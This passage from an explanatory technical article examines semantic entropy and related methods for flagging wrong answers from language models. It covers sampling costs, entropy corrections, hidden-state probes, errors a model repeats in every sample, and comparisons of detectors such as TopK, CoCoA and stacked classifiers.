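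Using a language model as a grader can introduce a related bias. In the *Nature* experiment, GPT-3.5 compared the sampled answers and GPT-4 graded the main one. If both models treat extra detail as a difference in meaning, GPT-3.5 could split compatible answers into several clusters, which raises the score, and GPT-4 could mark a correct answer wrong. The high score would then count as a successful flag even though the answer was correct.

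Labels are harder to trust on tasks with many acceptable outputs. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label answers on every task, including programming problems, where running the code would be a more direct test. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise in one sentence, a good summary can differ greatly from the reference. No detector exceeded 0.70 on XSum, but noisy labels could partly explain this.

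An operator can test for these problems before relying on a flag by having a person grade a random sample of answers without seeing their scores, then comparing the flag's AUROC with that of answer length alone. If semantic entropy still separates right from wrong among answers of similar length, the extra sampling adds information beyond length.

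## The cost of repeated sampling and ways to reduce it

Adding a flag with the settings from the *Nature* experiments raises the number of answers generated per question from one to eleven, with one to show the user and ten to compare and group by meaning. Kossen and colleagues estimate that repeated sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer, because researchers typically sample five to ten answers. The computation increases further when the model reasons at length or when the software checks a passage claim by claim.

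### The work for one question

The number of entailment tests depends on how much the answers disagree, because the software stops comparing a new answer once it matches a cluster. Ten answers with the same meaning need 9 comparisons, and ten with different meanings need 45. Ten answers that form clusters of 6, 3 and 1 need between 12 and 22, depending on which meanings appear first. Each comparison takes up to two tests, one in each direction, so ten answers can require up to 90 tests. If the first test in a comparison fails, the software can skip the second.

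A small entailment model can run these tests cheaply. McCabe and colleagues compared such a model with GPT-4o-mini on short answers that a person had already grouped. When the answers to a question had several meanings, the small model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84%. When all the answers meant the same thing, the small model agreed on 89% and GPT-4o-mini on 80%. GPT-4o-mini did better on another measure of agreement, but the difference hardly justifies paying for up to 90 calls to a larger model.

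The ten samples do not depend on one another, so a server with spare capacity can generate them at the same time. The wait is then about as long as the slowest answer takes, but the amount of computation stays the same. Software can also run all 90 entailment tests at once and discard the results it doesn't need. A few extra seconds hardly matter if a person reviews flagged answers later in the day, but they matter more in a live chat where the system must hold back an answer until its score is ready.

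Repeated sampling uses far more tokens when the model reasons at length, because each sample includes its own reasoning. Eleven answers of 50 tokens take 550 tokens, but adding 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer raises the total to 55,550. Software could avoid most of this by generating the reasoning once and resampling only the final answer. But an error in the shared reasoning would then lead most of the samples to the same wrong conclusion, removing the disagreement that the flag depends on.

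Checking each claim separately multiplies the work again. The biography test by Farquhar and colleagues used six questions per claim and three new answers per question, so each claim needed 18 answers. Their biographies averaged about seven claims, so checking a typical one takes 42 generated questions, 126 new answers and at least 126 comparisons.

The table below shows what the extra answers would cost at an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens. It assumes that the provider charges for reasoning as output, and it leaves out the cost of the input, the entailment tests and writing the questions.

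| Check | Extra output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers of 50 tokens | 500 | $0.005 |
| Ten answers of 50 tokens, each after 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 50,500 | $0.51 |
| Seven claims, 126 answers of 20 tokens | 2,520 | $0.03 |
| Seven claims, 126 answers of 20 tokens, each after 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 632,520 | $6.33 |

### Is it a small price to pay?

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* paper, Yarin Gal argued that where reliability matters, "computing semantic uncertainty is a small price to pay". Kossen and colleagues, including Gal, warn that the extra computation may limit semantic entropy to the most critical uses. Both views can be right, since whether the computation is worthwhile depends on the length of the samples and the quality of the flag.

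Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, gets 100 of them wrong, and each human review costs $3. Under the bell-curve approximation, a flag with an AUROC of 0.79 catches 62 of the wrong answers and also flags 180 right ones. Reviewing those 242 answers costs $726, and generating ten short samples per question adds $5, for a total of $731. Spending the same amount on reviewing randomly chosen answers would find about 24 errors.

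With long reasoning, the samples cost $505 instead of $5. The total of $1,231 would pay for 410 random reviews, which would find about 41 errors. The flag still finds more, but it would no longer do so if sampling cost $1.13 per question. For a flag with an AUROC of 0.60, which catches only 31 errors at the same false-positive rate, the break-even price is about $0.30 per question. At $0.51 per question, the operator would find more errors by dropping this flag and spending the money on random reviews.

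Gal's remark therefore holds for the experiments it accompanied, in which models answered in one sentence. It doesn't necessarily hold for reasoning models, even where accuracy is vital, because paying for samples leaves less money for reviewers.

### What small samples miss

Taking fewer samples is the obvious way to reduce compute, but it makes rare answers easier to miss. If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an answer with a probability of 0.05, this probability is 77% with five samples, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. An operator would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

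Missing a less common answer matters most when the common answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one 5% of the time, about 60% of ten-sample sets will contain only the wrong answer. In those sets, the flag can't distinguish the question from one the model always gets wrong.

The missed answers also lower the average entropy estimate. For this 95-to-5 split, the true entropy is 0.20 nats. Ten samples give a discrete semantic entropy of zero 60% of the time, 0.33 about 32% of the time and at least 0.50 otherwise, for an average of 0.15. By a standard approximation, the average shortfall is (K − 1)/2n, where K is the number of possible meanings and n is the number of samples, so doubling n roughly halves the shortfall. The approximation works best when n is large compared with K.

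McCabe and colleagues correct for this with an estimate of the coverage C, the share of possible meanings that the sample contains:

H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ]

The denominator is the probability that a meaning with share C pᵢ appears in the sample at all.

The Good–Turing version of C depends on how many meanings appear exactly once. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the estimated coverage is zero and the implied number of meanings is infinite. If no meaning appears exactly once, the estimated coverage is 1 and the correction has no effect. McCabe and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of meanings from the entailment model's probabilities for each pair of answers. They use this second estimate when all the answers differ in meaning, and otherwise use the larger of the two estimates.

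A correction can make scores accurate on average but still be far off on a single question. For the 95-to-5 split, the Good–Turing version raises the average score from 0.15 to 0.21, close to the true 0.20. But a sample split nine to one now scores 0.53 instead of 0.33, and a sample with only one meaning still scores zero. McCabe and colleagues found three questions on which their own estimate was about ten times too high because a very rare meaning had appeared early.

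McCabe and colleagues do not report how many samples the correction could save, but they found that it improved the detection of wrong answers. In a ranking of eleven methods across five models and three question sets, the corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, while ordinary semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. Two estimates of the number of meanings did as well or better, although they do not account for how often each meaning appears. An operator could record the estimated number of meanings without drawing more samples.

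### Letting the question decide how many samples it needs

If the number of samples is fixed, a question with an obvious answer gets as many as a doubtful one. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, propose a Bayesian estimator that assigns initial probabilities to the possible distributions of meanings and updates them after each sample. Sampling stops when the entropy estimate is precise enough.

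The belief starts with a small imaginary count, α, for each of the K possible meanings. After n samples, of which c have a given meaning, the expected share of that meaning is (c + α)/(n + Kα). Suppose there are three possible meanings, α is 0.5, and the first two answers agree. Counting gives the shared meaning a probability of 1 and an entropy of zero. The Bayesian estimate gives it 0.71 and leaves 0.14 for each of the others, so two matching answers aren't treated as proof of consistency. Because K is unknown, the software averages over several values, weighted by how often each occurred on a set of training questions.

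The estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. A meaning must be at least as probable as the combined probability of the distinct answers that express it. If the model gave the sentence "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" a probability of 0.9, and there are three possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.39 nats. A single sample can therefore be informative, whereas counting answers requires more than one.

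Ciosek and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The table shows their published AUROCs, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and question set, with the same number of samples for every question.

| Samples per question | Counting | Bayesian estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The estimator's advantage is large with two samples and small with five. When the number of samples could vary between questions, the estimator needed on average 59% as many as the methods in the *Nature* paper to reach the same AUROC. At that rate, an operator who now takes ten samples would need about six.

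The method needs token probabilities and a set of training questions, although nobody has to grade the answers. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 training questions from each dataset and generated 100 answers to each question. An operator who did the same for one dataset would generate 20,000 answers in advance. At four samples saved per question, it would take about 5,000 questions to save that many. The software must also check the early samples before deciding whether to draw more, which loses some of the speed of parallel sampling.

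The printed stopping rule appears to have its inequality reversed. It continues sampling until the variance of the entropy estimate reaches or exceeds a threshold, but the variance should fall as evidence accumulates. The accompanying explanation is that a higher threshold allows fewer samples, which makes sense only if sampling stops once the variance drops below the threshold.

### Semantic entropy probes

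A probe avoids repeated sampling at the time of use by predicting the entropy from the model's hidden states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a hidden state for every token. Kossen and colleagues train a logistic regression on one or more of these states:

1. The model answers a training question by always taking the most likely token, and the software saves the hidden states.
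2. The model answers the question ten more times at temperature 1, and the software calculates the discrete semantic entropy.
3. After repeating this for all the questions, the software chooses a threshold that divides the scores into a low and a high group, keeping the scores in each group as close as possible to the group's mean. With scores of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 1.83, it would fall between 0.33 and 1.61.
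4. The logistic regression learns to predict from the hidden states whether a question belongs to the high group.

Training the probe doesn't require knowing the right answers, so an operator could train it on real user questions. Once trained, it adds almost no computation to an ordinary answer. Kossen and colleagues tried reading the hidden state at the end of the answer and at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The earlier position worked slightly less well, but it would let a system decline a question without generating an answer.

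The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95 for short answers. They may partly rely on recognising the type of question. Probes on Llama 2 7B scored very high on BioASQ even in the model's early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that they had learned to spot yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

Another experiment gives better evidence that a probe tracks uncertainty. When the researchers added a source passage to each TriviaQA question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

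Kossen and colleagues compared how well the entropy probes and accuracy probes, which learn from graded answers, detect wrong answers. On familiar question sets, their average AUROCs differed by no more than about 0.03. On question sets absent from the training data, the entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Full sampling still performed better than either probe on unfamiliar questions.

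A probe needs access to hidden states, which rules out services that return only text. It is also specific to one model, so the operator has to collect new samples and retrain the probe whenever the model changes.

### Predicting the whole spread of answers

An entropy probe reduces the samples to one number. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small neural network to predict where a model's answers would fall in an embedding space. The network reads the hidden state at the end of the question and outputs a mixture of up to ten bell curves, each of which can represent a different kind of answer. For training, they sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions, or 128,000 answers, for each model and question set.

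They measure the predicted spread with Rényi entropy of order 2, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that two random draws match. For ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, that is −ln(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.78 nats. For normal distributions, an exact formula gives the corresponding value without sampling.

The table shows average AUROCs for seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and the researchers kept only those that make sense without multiple-choice options.

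| Method | Samples when in use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Accuracy probe | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Self-distillation | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |

Phillips and colleagues emphasise that their network performs about as well as the sampled spread it was trained to imitate. That is a low standard on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy from the same samples scored about 0.10 higher. They also compressed each embedding to 16 numbers to make it easier to predict. With 128 numbers, the sampled spread reached 0.757 on TriviaQA, while the network's best average was 0.703. An operator who only wants a flag would do better with the simpler entropy probe.

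An answer can also be scored by how well it fits the predicted distribution. These scores distinguished a model's own answer from a random answer to another question with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. A plausible wrong answer usually lies close to the right one in embedding space.

Phillips and colleagues also tested three of the networks on the question set they had not been trained on. The networks' average AUROC fell by 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU, which the researchers describe as a limited loss. On MMLU, however, the drop left an average of only 0.59 and removed more than a third of the margin over chance.

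Before using such a predictor, an operator can check how closely its scores follow the spread of sampled answers on new questions, without grading those answers. In a comparison of different network settings, the average rank correlation between the two was about 0.6 for Ministral 8B and 0.3 for Qwen3 4B. Networks that matched the spread more closely usually detected errors better.

### What a predictor inherits

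A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also learns the faults of that measure. If the entailment model wrongly treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, the probe will learn to predict high entropy for questions about dates. If the language model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the entropy is zero, and a perfect probe would also predict zero.

A network that predicts the sampled spread imperfectly can sometimes do better than the spread itself. Phillips and colleagues point out that the spread is zero whenever all the sampled answers are the same, while their network can still give the question a higher score if it resembles others on which the answers varied. They suggest that this partly explains why the network had a higher area under the precision–recall curve than the sampled spread for all seven models on TriviaQA. But they did not separately test cases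 where the model repeats the same wrong answer, and the network could, for the same reason, raise the scores of correct answers that the model gives consistently.

An operator could also use a predictor to choose which questions to sample. If a probe sent 30% of questions to the full procedure, the average number of extra answers would fall from ten to three. The system would miss every confabulation that the probe wrongly cleared, as well as the errors that full sampling misses, so the operator should also sample and grade some of the cleared questions.

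## Wrong answers that the model repeats

Semantic entropy is zero whether a model correctly names KRAS G12C as sotorasib's target in all ten samples or wrongly names KRAS G12D in all ten. No score based on agreement can separate these cases, because all the answers agree in both. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." A wrong answer that the model gives in every sample is called a repeated error, or a self-consistent error in some papers.

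### Why more samples do not help

Drawing more samples gives a more exact estimate of how much a model's answers vary, but they hardly vary when the model repeats an error. Suppose it gives a wrong answer 99% of the time. Ten samples will all agree in 90% of cases, and even with unlimited samples the entropy would only reach 0.06 nats. A right answer that the model gives 95% of the time would have an entropy of 0.20 nats, so the flag would rank it as more doubtful than the wrong answer.

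A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem either. If the two answers differ at a single token, sampling at temperature 2 turns the 99-to-1 split into 91 to 9, but it would do the same if the more likely answer were right.

Better grouping can fix a false merge, which also produces a score of zero, but it can't help when the answers really do agree.

### Testing detectors on repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well four kinds of detector find repeated errors. They used each model's greedy answer as the main answer and had Llama 3.1 70B grade it against a reference. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and used an entailment model to compare the answers in pairs. They counted an error as repeated only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

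Whether an error counts as repeated depends on the settings. Suppose a model chooses between a wrong and a right answer at one token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. All 15 samples give the wrong answer 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 21% of the time at temperature 1. Some of the repeated errors in this study would therefore vary at the temperature used in the *Nature* experiments. One false split among the 16 answers also makes a repeated error look like a varying one.

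The researchers tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For each model and question set, they built one test whose errors were all repeated and another whose errors all varied, with the same number of errors in each. Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The table shows the average of the eight results for each method.

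| Method | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, different question set from training | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, same question set as in training | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy scores low almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the sampled answers agreed, and nearly all of these should have an entropy of zero. A right answer with zero entropy ties with them, and any other right answer ranks as more doubtful. If every repeated error scored zero, the AUROC would be exactly half the share of right answers that also scored zero. An AUROC of 0.36 would then mean that 27% of the right answers scored above zero, and a reviewer would receive all of those before the first repeated error. Two of the eight results are slightly above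 0.5, so a few repeated errors must have scored above zero, perhaps because the software drew new samples to calculate entropy.

The same selection affects token probability, since an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. P(True) and the probes don't compare samples, so their declines are more informative. These declines show that the errors a disagreement check misses are also harder to find with other methods, at least when the evidence comes from the same model.

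The probes still did much better than chance, so a model's hidden states contain some evidence that a repeated answer is wrong. However, the researchers trained separate probes for repeated errors, and a probe trained on an ordinary mix of errors might do worse on them.

### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine instruction-tuned models, four from the Llama family (1 to 70 billion parameters) and five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion). As model size increased, varying errors fell sharply, while repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

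If this pattern is general, a flag based on disagreement will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying and 100 repeated errors on a test, while a large one makes 100 of each. With the average AUROCs in the table, the overall AUROC of semantic entropy would fall from 0.78 for the small model to 0.67 for the large one, even though the large model makes half as many errors.

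Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of the pattern. If a reference is wrong or out of date, a good model will give the true answer every time, and the grader will count it as a repeated error. Making the model larger would not remove these cases. The researchers report that a manual review of 300 grades found only one disagreement, but such a review can miss errors in the references.

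The *Nature* results also give some reason for caution about the trend. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy's average AUROC hardly varied between models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, whereas a growing share of repeated errors should have lowered it. The two studies used different generations of models and different sampling temperatures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. An operator who moves to a larger model should still measure the flag's performance again.

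### How often two models repeat the same error

Different models often make different repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error. The overlap would probably be higher between two similar models, because Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and may have answered many of the questions correctly. Tan and colleagues give the overlap for only this pair.

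They used the difference between models to build a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without generating an answer of its own. One probe estimates the chance of error from the first model's hidden states, and another does so from the verifier's. The software combines the two estimates:

score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores from the hidden states of the first model and the verifier, respectively, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose using separate questions. On repeated errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when they tested the probes on the same question set as in training, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other set.

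A larger verifier from another family worked best. For Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on SciQ, adding Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. Even Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the verifier having more knowledge. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight for the verifier was 1, so the first model's hidden states added nothing.

The verifier processes each answer once, so the method takes much less compute than sampling from two models. But it needs graded answers for training and access to hidden states, and it still misses errors that the two models share.

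### Preference training and the loss of variety

A base model usually goes through two further stages of training before people use it as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which people or another model choose the better of two responses. Two common methods of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the comparisons to train a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses them to adjust the language model directly.

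Preference training can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed answer. In the standard formulation of both methods, the ideal trained model gives a response y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp[r(y)/β]

where π₀ is the model before preference training, r is the reward, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose the model gives two answers equal probability and the raters prefer the first 60% of the time. The usual model of preferences then sets the difference in reward at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the first answer becomes 58 times as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of 98%. Ten samples would then all agree 84% of the time. If the raters preferred the first answer for its style or because they shared a misconception, it could easily be wrong.

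*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, but the ideal RLHF model would still use one of them nearly all the time.

 Actual training usually stops short of this ideal, so the size of the effect has to come from measurements.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often ten samples at temperature 1 formed a single cluster. The tests used the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA and limited answers to 40 tokens.

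| Model | Single-cluster cases | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr 7B | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The two versions of Qwen3 clearly differ, but the other tuned models had shares of only 0.5% to 5.5%, so tuning doesn't always make a model repeat itself. The base model's variety is not necessarily useful. Its average entropy was 2.16 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30, so nearly every question would have looked doubtful.

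Liu attributes the loss of variety mainly to DPO, but the evidence for this is weak. Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B with public checkpoints from each stage of training. Out of 200 questions, the number with a single cluster of answers rose from none in the base model to three after supervised fine-tuning and eight after DPO. The average number of clusters fell by about 0.6 at each stage. For Tulu 3, the average rose slightly after preference training and a further stage of reinforcement learning. Qwen3, the model with the large effect, has no public checkpoint between the two stages, so Liu could not test which stage caused the effect.

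### How grouping changes the share

Liu's main grouping method compares spelling. It lists the pairs of adjacent characters in two answers and puts the answers in the same cluster if they share at least 40% of the distinct pairs. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" share seven of nine pairs, or 78%, so this method would treat them as the same answer. It can also separate paraphrases that use different words.

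The share of single-cluster cases varied widely with the method used. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, it was 40% with character pairs and 79% with embeddings. On the 200-question subset, it was 28.5% with character pairs and between 6% and 9% with three entailment models. Liu describes character pairs as the most conservative measure, but the entailment results contradict this.

The gap was even wider for Mistral 7B, whose share was 1% with character pairs but 78% and 92% with two embedding models on the first 50 questions. The two embedding models' cluster counts per question had a correlation of only 0.03. This suggests that at least one of them was a poor guide to which questions had consistent answers, although Liu treats the two high shares as independent confirmation.

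The reported effects of the similarity cut-off also contradict each other. A stricter cut-off should reduce the share of single-cluster cases, but the share rises in one passage and falls in another. The share also depends on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, the share with character pairs fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit from 40 to 200 tokens.

Even if measured reliably, the share of questions that produce a single cluster would not show how often the model repeats an error, because it counts right and wrong answers alike. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model correctly answered all ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body. Liu advises against relying on sampling if more than 5% of questions produce a single cluster, but a model that knows most of the answers would exceed that limit because it is consistently right. Grading a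 sample of the single-cluster answers would show how many are wrong.

The paper is a single-author preprint covering open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision. It supports the conclusion that tuning can greatly reduce the variety of some models' answers. It doesn't establish how often this produces repeated errors, or whether the same happens in much larger commercial models.

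*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model by comparing Llama 3.1 70B with an RLHF-only variant. The variant had a worse AUROC (0.498, down from 0.591) but a better calibration error (0.325, down from 0.365). This is only one pair of models, and the first model's AUROC was not much better than chance.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have a less predictable effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can raise or lower the variety of a model's outputs towards that of its training examples. The outcome depends on the model and the data.

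Greater consistency is also a poor reason to prefer one model over another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how consistently models apply medical concepts across related prompts with how easily they make known medical mistakes. After adjusting for medical knowledge, it found that higher consistency was associated with more mistakes across 440 model-concept combinations. But within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts caused mistakes. The study varied the prompts instead of resampling one question, so it doesn't directly test semantic entropy.

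### Other reasons a model repeats an error

Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training text and biases from supervised training as possible causes of repeated errors, but leave the question open.

A misconception does not always produce a repeated error. Liu asked a model what Paul Revere said during his midnight ride. Some answers gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and others gave the historical version, "The Regulars are coming out". The training text probably contains both, so the samples disagree, and that disagreement could be used to flag the answers for review. A repeated error is more likely when the training text rarely contradicts the misconception.

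Facts that change after training are another likely source of repeated wrong answers. If the training text names only a former office-holder, the model may give that name every time. Liu found that accuracy on FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, fell from 22.9% for facts that predate the training cut-off to 2.0% for the post-2025 group. Liu did not report how often the model repeated the same outdated answer.

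The prompt can also make the model repeat a wrong answer. If a system gives the model a document with a wrong figure, the model may copy that figure into every sample. The answers would then agree because they share a source.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a medical question that both Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version answer wrongly. The tuned version consistently gives the same wrong answer, while the base version does not. An ordinary benchmark would record the same error for both. The paper argues that measuring uncertainty can't address such persistent errors, which may require better training data or checks against outside sources.

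### Errors that survive rewording

A model may repeat an error only because of how the question is worded. To test for this, Kim and colleagues asked each question in up to 30 other wordings, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If any of these variants corrects an error, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer two, although they know that the story is about Noah.

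They call an error that no variant corrects a "confabulation", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in the *Nature* paper. The table compares the two usages, assuming that the model never expresses doubt.

| Model's behaviour | *Nature* paper | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one wrong answer, but a rewording produces the right one | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
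| Repeats one wrong answer under every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives various wrong answers and never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the right answer in some samples and a wrong one in others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Neither of the new categories is therefore the same as a repeated error, and both include errors that semantic entropy can flag.

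This may explain why the detection results are less clear than the paper suggests by calling confabulations a "blind spot". Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions when the model was not invited to express doubt. When it was, they missed 50% of confabulations and again 36% of semantic illusions. But only 4% of the errors still counted as confabulations in that condition, and the miss rates varied widely between detectors.

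An instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know" had a larger effect. It reduced the share of errors classed as confabulations from 36% to 4% and raised the share on which the model expressed doubt under at least one variant from 2% to 32%. Many persistent errors therefore came from questions on which the model would sometimes admit doubt if the prompt allowed it. Because one admission among many variants was enough to count, a single extra request would reveal fewer of these errors.

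Rewording a question can show that the model's answer is unstable, but not which answer is right. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly on only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama 3.1 8B on 13%. At the lower rate, a reviewer who tried five rewordings would have about an even chance of seeing the right answer at least once, and would still need another source to recognise it.

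## Adding evidence other than disagreement

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, there is no disagreement to measure, so detecting the error requires another kind of evidence. The options differ in the access they need and the errors they can detect.

| Evidence | Access needed | Repeated errors it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A service that returns them | Those the model writes with some hesitation |
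| Logits (raw token scores) | Usually the model's weights | Those with unusually low raw scores |
| A second model's answers | Text from both models | Those the second model doesn't share |
| Gradients | The model's weights | Those that rest on fragile memorisation |
| Fine-tuning for varied answers | The model's weights and training data | Those for which the model has a plausible alternative |
| A trusted source | The source and a way to search it | Those the source contradicts |

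### Token probabilities from the same samples

Suppose a model gives KRAS G12D a probability of 0.9 as sotorasib's target and G12C a probability of 0.1. If the model is sampled ten times, all ten samples will name G12D in 35% of cases, and the semantic entropy will be zero. The token probabilities will still show that the model gave G12C some probability.

Pawar and colleagues turn this information into a score called TopK, which uses the samples already drawn for semantic entropy:

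TopK = (1/N) Σ Hᵢ + Var(ℓᵢ)

For each of the N answers, Hᵢ is the average entropy per token, calculated from the k most likely candidates at each position. The second term is the variance of ℓᵢ across the answers, where ℓᵢ is the average log-probability of the chosen tokens in answer i. The score is high if the model often had several similarly likely tokens to choose from, or if it was much more confident in some answers than in others.

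The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of 30 to 200 questions. They normally drew ten answers at temperature 1 and requested five candidates per token. Among questions whose answers formed a single cluster, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven sets. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the set, scored below the median for right answers. With an uninformative score, 50% would fall below it, so TopK ranged from useful to slightly worse than chance.

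TopK's performance also depends on how many candidates the service returns for each token. On a set of finance questions, its AUROC was 0.62 with one candidate, 0.70 with two and 0.74 with five. GPT-5.4 returned only one. A single candidate has zero entropy, so for that model TopK measured only the variation in confidence between answers.

### Combining probabilities with disagreement

Pawar and colleagues also trained two detectors on graded answers. The Gated detector uses semantic entropy when the answers form several clusters. When they form only one, it uses a logistic regression to estimate the chance of error from the token probabilities. The Stacked detector runs the regression on every question, using semantic entropy, the token probabilities and the number of clusters.

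Gated ranks entropies and estimated probabilities on one scale, so it can put questions in the wrong order. A single-cluster question with an estimated error probability of 0.6 ranks above a question whose answers split 8 to 2, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats, even if the split is more often a sign of error.

CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no graded answers for training. It multiplies the model's uncertainty about the displayed answer by that answer's average difference from the samples:

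CoCoA = u × (1/N) Σ (1 − sᵢ)

Here u is the negative log-probability of the displayed answer, either in total or per token, and sᵢ is the cosine similarity between that answer and sample i. Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA gives G12C and G12D different scores when the model produces both. But if every sample matches the displayed answer word for word, the second factor and the score are both zero, however low the token probabilities are. CoCoA can therefore flag a repeated error only if its wording varies.

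The table shows the AUROCs for GPT-5.4, using one version of each method. The graded score is the von Neumann entropy of the answers' similarities, without clustering.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded score | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
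| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Long documents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy did not rank first on any of the seven sets. The graded score beat it by a wide margin on the financial summaries, but only with GPT-5.4. The graded score was only 0.50 there with GPT-5.1 and 0.31 with Llama 3.3 70B, whose wrong summaries varied less than its right ones. Two long summaries are almost never worded identically, so the graded score may partly reflect style instead of conflicting facts.

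Across 26 combinations of model and question set, Stacked led or tied in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and the semantic scores in one. These counts favour Stacked slightly, because the researchers counted the best of its three versions, while TopK had only one. Stacked's best version also came within 0.05 of the leading AUROC in 20 of the 26 combinations, which is a better argument for it.

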